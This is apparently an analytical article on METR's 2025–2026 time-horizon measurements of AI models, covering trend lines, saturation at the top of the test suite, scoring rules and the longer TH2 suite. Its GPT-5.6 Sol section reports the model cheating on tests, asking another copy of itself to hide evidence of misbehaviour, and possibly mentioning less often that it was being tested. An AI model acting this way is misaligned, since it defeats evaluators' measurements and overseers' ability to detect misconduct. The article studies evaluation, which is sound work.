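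The seven-month trend doesn't reach 12 hours until the end of March 2027, so Opus 4.6 was nearly 14 months ahead of it and three months ahead of the faster trend. Opus 4.6's interval starts at 5 hours, which excludes the slower trend's prediction but not the faster one's. That exclusion is uncertain because the trends start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon, which has its own error. If that model's true horizon were 97 minutes, which is within its interval, the seven-month trend would reach 5 hours by Opus 4.6's release date.

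The horizon had doubled in the 56 days since GPT-5.2. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and some of it does seem to depend on how the horizon is calculated. In March METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several other reasonable ways, and nearly all of them gave a shorter one.

| How the horizon is calculated | 50% time horizon (hours) | Gap to seven-month line | Gap to four-month line |
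|---|---|---|---|
| February method, with the penalty | 14.5 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| Corrected method | 12.0 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5.3 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

The gaps are based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet staying at 60 minutes, which is roughly right because METR found that most of these changes barely affect older models.

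Of the alternatives to METR's method, a single slope shared by all models has the most support. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results, the shared slope did better than separate slopes or any other curve METR tried. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found the same on METR's data, with the shared slope ahead on all but one of twelve measures of accuracy. So separate slopes seem to add more noise than information, and Opus 4.6's unusually flat curve may be partly noise.

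The adjustment for human times is much less certain. METR added increasing amounts of random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to a suite with no error. The analysis couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

The drop to 7.2 hours on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public, as are 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks. Opus 4.5 never solved the RE-Bench task on training a small chat model, and it solved three others in a quarter to a half of its runs. Opus 4.6 solved three of those four tasks every time and the fourth in 86% of runs. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The tasks are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at in general. METR thinks the scores are legitimate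 and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon estimate.

Every row of the table is at least 0.8 doublings above the seven-month line. Whether Opus 4.6 was also above the four-month line depends on methodological choices, and the alternatives mostly put it close to that line.

### Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Mythos Preview came out 407 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the seven-month line was at 3.8 hours and the four-month line was at 10. If its horizon is taken as exactly 16 hours, it was 2.1 doublings above the seven-month line and 0.7 above the four-month line. The seven-month line reaches 16 hours in late June 2027.

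This result is the strongest evidence against the old trend up to that date. The bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, is more than twice the seven-month prediction. For the seven-month trend to reach 8.5 hours, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would need to have been about 136 minutes, well above the top of that model's interval (106 minutes). The four-month prediction is inside the new result's interval, near the bottom.

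METR published the estimate with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR described measurements in that range as "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage". One of the longest tasks is to fix the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

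With five tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. An increase from 40% to 60% multiplies the time horizon by about 2.5 on a curve of normal steepness. The shorter tasks make the fit somewhat more stable, but they provide little information about the task length at which a strong model's success rate falls to 50%. METR therefore gives no precise figures above the threshold.

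*The Customer Is the Builder* follows its source in leaving models with 50% horizons above 16 hours out of its trend fit. This excludes unreliable points, but the fit can gain no new records once the frontier has passed 16 hours. The trend line therefore stops at Opus 4.6, however fast later models improve.

### How saturation pushes an estimate up or down

When a model nears the top of the test's range, its estimated time horizon can be too high as well as too low, because the estimate comes from a curve extended beyond most of METR's tasks.

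Take a made-up agent with a true horizon of 32 hours and a normal slope of 0.6. It solves 95% of one-hour tasks and 77% of eight-hour tasks, and the suite contains nothing longer. A curve through those two points correctly gives 32 hours. Small faults in the data change the answer a great deal:

- Suppose 15% of the eight-hour tasks have broken scoring, so that nobody can pass them. The agent's success rate there falls to 65%, and its estimated horizon falls to 14 hours.
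- Suppose instead that the eight-hour tasks are sound, but the agent makes a few odd slips on one-hour tasks and solves 90% of them. The curve becomes flatter, and the estimated horizon rises to 98 hours.

The same faults barely change the estimate for an agent with a true horizon of two hours. The broken tasks lower it to 1.9 hours, and slips in the same proportion lower it to 1.8. The agent's success rate crosses one half between the two groups of tasks, so the data constrain the curve on both sides.

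Real models show the second effect. When METR erased failures on very short tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by a quarter, but no other model's changed substantially. Overestimates of how long tasks take humans also raise strong models' horizon estimates. Broken or ambiguous tasks lower them and account for a growing share of failures as models improve.

For Opus 4.6 the upward errors seem to have been larger, judging by METR's alternative calculations. For Mythos Preview the balance is unknown.

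### The 80% horizons

The 80% time horizons are short enough to fall within the range where METR has plenty of tasks. Mythos Preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes, less than a fifth of the 16-hour limit. The 80% figures are therefore a useful check on the 50% figures near the top of the test's range, although fitting other reasonable curves changes Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by up to a factor of two, mostly upward.

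Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon on TH1.1 was 10 minutes. From there the lines predict the following.

| Model | 80% time horizon (minutes) | Seven-month prediction | Four-month prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 26 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 31 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 32 | 77 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 186 | 38 | 101 |

The first three are on the four-month line or slightly above it, and Mythos Preview is 0.9 doublings above it. Opus 4.6 is not an outlier on this measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, had a time horizon 20 minutes longer.

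The record 80% time horizon rose from o3's 24 minutes in April 2025 to GPT-5.2's 55 minutes in December, doubling every 200 days, which is close to the old rate. At the end of that year, it was reasonable to think the speed-up was a single jump at o3. With Mythos Preview included, the doubling time since o3 is 120 days. Much of that change depends on Mythos Preview alone, but its 80% horizon is more than twice the previous best.

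The 80% horizons also help in judging how far to trust the two record 50% horizons. A model's 50% horizon is usually about five times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 186 minutes would give a 50% horizon of 15.5 hours, close to METR's 16, so its record fits its success on shorter tasks. Opus 4.6's 70 minutes would give under six hours, half its official estimate. That estimate requires the model's success rate to fall unusually slowly as tasks get longer.

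### Whether the record rests on Anthropic's models

Without Anthropic's models, growth in early 2026 looks much slower. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 over twelve weeks, and their horizons were 5.9, 5.8 and 5.7 hours, even though METR ran GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting than the other two. The longest horizon outside Anthropic grew from about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 6.4 hours for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, doubling roughly every seven and a half months. Throughout that period, the leading models outside Anthropic stayed about one doubling above the seven-month trend line.

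The widening gap in early 2026 therefore comes from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic's records count in full towards the trend, and it is not unusual for one company to lead for a few months. But the evidence for the gap rests on two measurements at the edge of the suite's range. Opus 4.6's lead over rival models is uncertain. Its horizon on private tasks is 7.2 hours, not far above Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and METR found that dropping the public tasks generally changed other models' horizons by only 5–10%. Mythos Preview's lead is far larger, with even the bottom of its interval above the central estimates of all the GPT and Gemini models in the table.

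GPT-5.4's place also depends on how METR treats cheating. According to a news report by Smith, its time horizon is 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule, which doesn't count successful cheats as successes, and 13 hours if they are counted. The 13-hour figure isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours because the two use different scoring rules.

### The models METR left unplaced

Results for several newer models might have shown whether other companies had caught up, but METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon. METR says it publishes a figure when a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. It cites limited staff time for the models it skips, and did not attribute these gaps to the suite's limit. GPT-5.5 is the most important omission, because OpenAI's horizons had been flat since December.

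The obvious remedy was to add longer tasks, but that was expensive. METR pays the people it times at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubted that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to attempt one. METR had also built a set of long coding tasks, MirrorCode, with the research group Epoch AI, but they were less representative of the work in the suite, and models had partly saturated them before they were finished.

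In June 2026, still without longer tasks, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities and published no time horizon. It judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. This is weak support for any particular trend line, because a test that gives no upper bound can show that a model has not fallen below the line but cannot distinguish a model on the line from one far above it. METR published results from longer tasks in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

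## GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that depend on how cheating is counted

On 26 June 2026 METR reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1. The model cheated so often that its estimated 50% time horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. The lowest figure is between the seven-month and four-month lines, and the other two are far above both. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

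### The evaluation and its terms

Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version, to a "railfree" version that presumably lacks some of the usual safety restrictions, and to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot study of the risks from AI companies' internal models.

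METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions because of their review. OpenAI could still have legally blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on information that is now public. The time horizons come from METR's own tasks, so they are less subject to this restriction than the unpublished evidence METR used alongside them.

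GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests and by using methods the tasks forbade. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software, though its summary doesn't give the rate. METR thinks such rates also depend on the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a related tendency in separate coding tests, where GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

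### Three estimates from the same runs

METR usually counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also calculated the time horizon with those runs counted as successes and with them left out.

The gaps below treat 26 June 2026 as the release date, 487 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

- The seven-month line predicts 60 × 2^(487/213) ≈ 293 minutes, or 4.9 hours.
- The four-month line predicts 60 × 2^(487/122) ≈ 955 minutes, or 15.9 hours.

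| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Gap to seven-month line | Gap to four-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours (5–40) | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Left out | 71 hours (13–11,400) | +3.9 | +2.2 |
| As successes | over 270 hours (no interval given) | over +5.8 | over +4.1 |

OpenAI's system card is dated 9 July. Counting from that day would lower the gaps by about a tenth of a doubling at most.

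The seven-month line reaches 11.3 hours in March 2027 and 270 hours in November 2029. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes the estimate by at least two years and eight months of progress at the old rate, far more than the usual uncertainty in a single estimate.

METR gives a reason to distrust each estimate. The 11.3-hour estimate depends heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the runs identified as cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the upper bound of that estimate's interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The two higher estimates are also extrapolations, because TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours.

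Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't set a record. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours, just below Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and further below Claude Mythos Preview's 16 or more. It therefore doesn't count as a frontier model and can't be used to test either trend line. Under either of the other rules, it would hold the record by a wide margin.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

A run adds the most information to the fit when the agent has about an even chance of success. The information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.02 at 98%, so a run at 98% adds about a thirteenth as much information as a run at 50%. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a forum essay, argues that this result adds almost nothing to the model's 94% success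 rate on tasks that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. For a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depends on a few dozen long tasks.

A hypothetical agent solves 90% of a large set of one-hour tasks. It also attempts ten 16-hour tasks once each, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three.

If the cheats are left out, the agent has solved four of seven long tasks.

- The log-odds of success are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 at one hour and ln(4/3) = 0.29 at 16 hours.
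- They fall by 1.91 over four doublings, so *β* = 0.48.
- They reach zero 2.20/0.48 ≈ 4.6 doublings above one hour, which is about 24 hours.

The table gives the result for each rule. Its last two columns show what the horizon would have been if the agent had solved one fewer or one more long task.

| How the three cheats count | Long tasks solved | 50% time horizon | One fewer solved | One more solved |
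|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 4 of 10 | 10 hours | 7 hours | 16 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 7 | 24 hours | 12 hours | 116 hours |
| As successes | 7 of 10 | 91 hours | 30 hours | 1,800 hours |

Removing three tasks more than doubles the horizon, because all three had counted as failures and lowered the curve. Without them the curve is flatter and crosses 50% beyond the longest task. A single extra success then multiplies the horizon by nearly five, compared with 1.5 when the cheats count as failures.

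METR runs each task six times, so a task drops out of the data only if the agent cheated in every usable run. Leaving tasks out can also lower a time horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR got a lower horizon for Opus 4.6 when it excluded the public tasks.

### The case for each rule

The strongest reason for counting cheats as failures is that METR's standard method already does so, so only the 11.3-hour figure can be compared with the other models' horizons and with the 60 minutes at which both lines start. The rule also fits what users want, which is for the agent to do the work. A shortcut doesn't deserve credit for a 16-hour task, because 16 hours is how long people need to do the task properly.

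Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. If two models are equally able, the one that cheats more gets the shorter horizon, so the estimate partly measures how inclined a model is to cheat. METR thinks prompts and task wording affect cheating, so a change of wording could also alter the horizon without any change in ability.

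Counting cheats as successes is hard to defend as a measurement, but it provides a useful upper bound. Without the cheat, each of those runs would have ended in either an honest success or a failure. The usual rule counts them all as failures, and the opposite rule counts them all as successes. Apart from sampling error and any cheating METR missed, GPT-5.6 Sol's honest horizon should be somewhere between the two results. The upper bound matters for a safety assessment, where the dangerous mistake is to underestimate a model, but here it is too high to rule anything out.

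Leaving out the cheating runs treats them as missing data, which would be fair if cheating had nothing to do with whether the agent could have solved the task. In the made-up suite, 24 hours is the right answer only if the agent would have solved four-sevenths of the tasks it cheated on, the same share it solved of the others. This is unlikely, because METR found in its work on internal models that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. If GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated mostly when it was stuck, leaving out those runs mainly removes runs that would have failed, and its time horizon without cheating is probably closer to 11 hours than to 71.

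A better remedy would be to repair the tasks or reword the instructions so that the model does not cheat, then run it again, because no scoring rule can determine what the model would have done in a run if it had not cheated.

### The effect on the trend and on earlier records

How cheating was counted made little difference to o3's estimated time horizon in April 2025. For GPT-5.4 in March 2026, counting cheats as successes lengthened the horizon by 1.2 doublings, to 13 hours, judging by the figures in Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference is at least 4.6 doublings. The difference has grown partly because cheating has become more frequent and partly because the fitted curve now extends beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

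The rule for counting cheating also changes the apparent growth rate. In the 113 days between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best horizon doubled once under the usual rule, about as fast as the four-month line. If cheats count as successes, it doubled every 26 days or faster. Measured from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours in December 2025, it doubled every 210 days under the usual rule, which is the old pace. Neither pair of models is a good basis for a rate.

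Cheating extended beyond one OpenAI model. According to a progress report for March to June 2026, METR found cheating in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. The report includes this figure in its evidence about how the most advanced agents behave, but doesn't give a rate for each record-holder.

METR reviews suspicious runs before it publishes, so the 16% figure doesn't mean that 16% of the successes behind its published horizons were false. But the horizons depend heavily on that review. Suppose the made-up agent appears to solve six of the ten long tasks, which gives a horizon of 30 hours. If one of those six successes (17%) was a cheat, the correct horizon is 16 hours. In this example, missing cheats at roughly the rate METR found inflates the horizon by about nine-tenths of a doubling.

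Any cheating that METR missed would make the trend look too steep, because recent records depend far more than early ones on the long tasks where METR found this cheating. Halving the estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would still leave them about one doubling above the seven-month line, but it would put them slightly below the four-month line. There is no evidence that METR missed nearly that much cheating in either model's runs.

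METR can only fail the runs where it detects cheating, so undetected cheating counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of detected cheating made the problem visible, but a low rate in a later model could mean that it cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour reassuring in one respect, because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected it and reported incidents from its own internal use. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training would give a model a reason to conceal its intentions. But the reported incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

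Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points to a finding by Apollo Research, another safety group with early access, that might complicate the reassuring reading. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have noticed less, or it may have said less about what it noticed. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in its own evaluation, so GPT-5.6 Sol was certainly aware of it to some extent.

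### How METR placed the model without a time horizon

METR concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art". It therefore judged that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework, for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's system card makes the stronger claim that all three GPT-5.6 models are below the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement.

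METR's judgement fits the 11.3-hour estimate and makes 270 hours very unlikely, but the evidence behind it is weaker than a measured horizon. METR based it partly on benchmark scores that its summary doesn't include, so readers can't compare them with other models' results. METR also assumed that the trend held, so GPT-5.6 Sol can't count as evidence for the trend.

Mythos Preview therefore kept the record, at 16 hours or more. The four-month line reached 16 hours on 27 June, the day after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

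## The longer test suite of November 2026 and the GPT-6 generation

By mid-2026 METR could no longer measure the time horizons of the strongest models, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the range of its TH1.1 test suite. It added no model to its time-horizon chart between May and at least September. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update based on longer tasks (TH2). In it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have a time horizon of about a working week, far above the trend line that doubles every seven months and at or above the one that doubles every four months. METR puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. It also tried out tasks that need judgement, such as designing a test for AI systems, and the models did much worse on them.

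### What the longer tasks add

The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in METR's earlier suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The need for longer tasks had been clear since June, when METR could not put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's time horizon with the tasks it had.

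METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as repeated one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Timing people on such work is slow and expensive, and the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The human times for TH1.1's longest tasks were also mostly estimates.

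Because both suites measure task length in human time, a three-hour task from TH1.1 and a 60-hour task from TH2 can go into the same logistic fit. The new tasks extend the curve to longer durations without replacing the data on shorter ones. The hypothetical agent with a true horizon of 32 hours would solve 95% of one-hour tasks, 77% of eight-hour tasks and 35% of 64-hour tasks. To show how much the longer tasks help, the table gives its estimated horizon with and without the 64-hour tasks, assuming equal numbers of tasks at each length.

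| Fault in the data | Horizon without the 64-hour tasks | Horizon with them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| 15% of the eight-hour tasks have broken scoring | 14 hours | 25 hours |
| Odd slips lower success on one-hour tasks to 90% | 98 hours | 31 hours |
| Human times for the 64-hour tasks are twice too long | no effect | about 60 hours |

Small faults put the estimate anywhere from 14 to 98 hours without the longest tasks, but only between 25 and 31 hours with those tasks included, because the curve no longer has to be extrapolated past the data. The last row shows the effect of misjudging task length. If the 64-hour tasks actually take 32 hours, the agent solves half of them, and its estimated horizon is almost twice the true one. So TH2 should reduce the errors that made TH1.1 unreliable above 16 hours, but its results depend more on how well METR's researchers estimate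 the length of tasks that few people have finished.

### Scoring GPT-6 Astra

Faisal cites The Information, a technology news site, for GPT-6 Astra's figure of about a work week, and gives no interval. The scores below assume this means a 40-hour time horizon at 50%, METR's usual headline measure. They use two dates, 1 September 2026 and 20 November, the day METR published its results for public models.

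| Date | Seven-month line | Gap | Four-month line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | 6.1 hours | +2.7 | 23 hours | +0.8 |
| 20 November 2026 | 7.9 hours | +2.3 | 37 hours | +0.1 |

The seven-month line doesn't reach 40 hours until April 2028, so GPT-6 Astra was 16 to 19 months ahead of it. The four-month line reaches 40 hours around 5 December 2026. "About a week" is imprecise, but reading it as 30 or 50 hours instead of 40 changes the gaps by less than half a doubling.

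The missing interval for GPT-6 Astra probably makes little difference to its comparison with the seven-month line. One of the widest intervals METR has published, for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1, reached down to the estimate divided by 2.6. The same ratio would put the lower end for GPT-6 Astra at about 15 hours. The line's starting point is also uncertain, but if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the line would still be at only 10.7 hours on 1 September and 13.9 hours on 20 November. Even with both errors at these extremes, GPT-6 Astra would be slightly above the line.

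Errors in the human times could change the result more. They would put GPT-6 Astra on the seven-month line only if METR had overestimated the times for its long tasks by a factor of five to seven on average. Single estimates are sometimes that far off, but errors that large would have to be in the same direction across most of the suite.

The result is much less informative about the four-month line. That line's prediction of 23 hours is well inside any interval of normal width around 40 hours, and a later release date almost eliminates the gap. If the lengths of the long tasks were overestimated by a factor of two, GPT-6 Astra would be about a quarter of a doubling below the line with the earlier release date and nearly a full doubling below it with the later one.

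Another unknown is how METR counted cheating by GPT-6 Astra, which Faisal's account doesn't specify. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on the rule METR used for cheating. If METR kept its usual rule for GPT-6 Astra, the 40 hours would be comparable with the earlier records.

### The 3.6-month doubling time

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, grows tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold on the four-month line and 3.3-fold on the seven-month line.

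METR's headline figure in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months, and the new rate is almost twice as fast. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which makes the new rate look like a minor revision.

Much of this had already appeared in the TH1.1 results. The horizon grew from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 as follows.

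- Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours after 346 days, which is a doubling every 97 days.
- Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours after 407 days, a doubling every 102 days or faster.
- GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours after 554 days if the count stops on 1 September, or 634 if it stops on 20 November. That is a doubling every 104 or 119 days.

The longer tasks therefore didn't create the fast pace, since the last two records on the old suite imply a pace at least as fast. The most useful thing TH2 adds to the comparison with the March 2025 line is evidence that these two records were probably not just artefacts of saturation. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had looked strong only because their curves ran past the end of the data, a suite with longer tasks should have brought the next models back toward the older trend, and it didn't. Published scores for the same models on both suites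 would make this evidence stronger.

METR estimated the 3.6-month doubling time from data that include the new models, so it is not a prediction of their results. The drop from seven months to 3.6 could mean that growth is steepening or that it settled into one faster rate around 2024. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the shape of the whole curve.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. Halving the time for every task in both suites would halve every horizon and leave the slope unchanged, but an error in only the long tasks would change the slope. If the new tasks are half as long as METR estimated, GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 20 hours, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counted to 1 September, rises from 104 days to 128. If they are twice as long, it falls to 88 days. Even 128 days is close to the four-month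 rate and far from the seven-month one.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published nine days after METR's update, is reassuring on the same point. It carried the uncertainty in METR's human times through to the trend in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable, shifting by a factor of 2.3 when the error in the human times was as large as the typical difference between people. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are and the best models' horizons would be understated, so correcting this bias would make the growth faster.

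### Tasks that need judgement

All the tasks discussed so far have checkable answers, and such tasks also suit reinforcement learning best. Choosing a research direction is different, because it may be months before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

METR therefore included some tasks that depend on this sort of judgement. In one, the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, as METR's own staff do. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

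The second task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of arguments that people have rated. METR (2026) used it in September when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, alongside the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Speedrun results can be compared by training time. There is no such measure for the quality of an argument about consciousness, and the nearest substitute is the opinion of people who have thought about the subject.

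METR rated the evaluation designs of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Since none of the designs was useful, the bar is probably lower than what METR would need in order to adopt a design.

It's also hard to judge how bad a result of zero useful designs is. If METR scored 30 designs and found none useful, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. A fair comparison would need the share of human proposals that METR's staff find useful, which may also be low, since most ideas for evaluations are never built. The argument-scoring result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison.

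Models had shown weakness at this sort of work earlier in the year. In an open-ended research task in June, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. The model also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. METR thought it was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR had a task for testing this kind of work called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) used it on Claude Mythos 5.1.

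METR's account of the next model keeps the two kinds of ability apart. In its November summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its speedrun results and information from Anthropic. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely. (Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for these autumn models, and METR signed off on the final texts.)

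These results limit what the trend can describe. A 40-hour horizon applies to week-long tasks with clear instructions and a definite way to check the result. Designing an evaluation can also take a person a week, but a model with that horizon may almost never succeed at it. Averaging the two kinds of task into one "general" horizon would hide this difference, and the result would depend mostly on how many of each METR included.

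The judgement results also cannot give a rate of their own, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are grades on a scale without units. Over the same year, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold, but there is no way to convert that growth into a change in grade. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. The update also includes only a few such tasks, so one good or bad result could change the overall finding.

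### How outside researchers responded

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and said much more research was needed to understand it fully.

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on the real tasks its employees give them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) bases a much sharper criticism on this gap. It compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, both at an 80% success rate. Google's internal horizon is about nine minutes and OpenAI's is about 12, or 16 after an adjustment that Faisal mentions. For the same models, Naam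 finds that the extrapolated horizons are 41 and 33 times longer.

The extrapolated horizons come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, rather than from METR's own measurements. Naam converts the index into a METR horizon, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. METR's own result, a 50% horizon of 40 hours, suggests an 80% horizon of only about eight hours, since the 80% horizon is usually about a fifth as long. The conversion is therefore probably too high by a factor of about three, which would reduce the frontier's lead over OpenAI's internal figure from 133-fold to about 40-fold.

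Part of the 40-fold difference arises because METR's human times are for newcomers to a project, and an employee who knows the code would finish the same job faster. But that could explain only a factor of three or perhaps five. The rest presumably reflects vague requests, unwritten requirements and work that no automatic test can check, all of which METR's tasks mostly leave out by design. METR had earlier found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it.

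Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. Two of the six, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's capabilities index, so their strong benchmark results didn't carry over to these tasks.

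If the horizon on real work stayed 40 times shorter than on METR's tasks, it would still double just as fast and, at 3.6 months per doubling, reach each level about 19 months later. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, so the gap is widening. A METR employee had guessed in April 2025 that this would happen. Four months of data from one company is thin support, and growth on real work could be slower than METR's simply because employees delegate harder tasks to better models. Still, this is the first direct evidence on whether the horizon on real work grows as fast as METR's, which METR's own suites can't measure.

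### What METR has measured since

Ten days after the update, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot of another way to compare models. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a model from the next generation. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which adapts an existing model to new data. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

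The pilot measures how much faster a person works with a better model, not how long a task the model can finish alone, so METR can't use it to place Fable 5 on the time-horizon chart. It also covers only one task, which is scored by time. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main reports. The pilot avoids the problem that limits TH2, because nobody has to estimate how long the task would take a person without AI. As of early December 2026, the horizons in the November update were still METR's latest.

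## Forecasts of time horizons compared with what was measured

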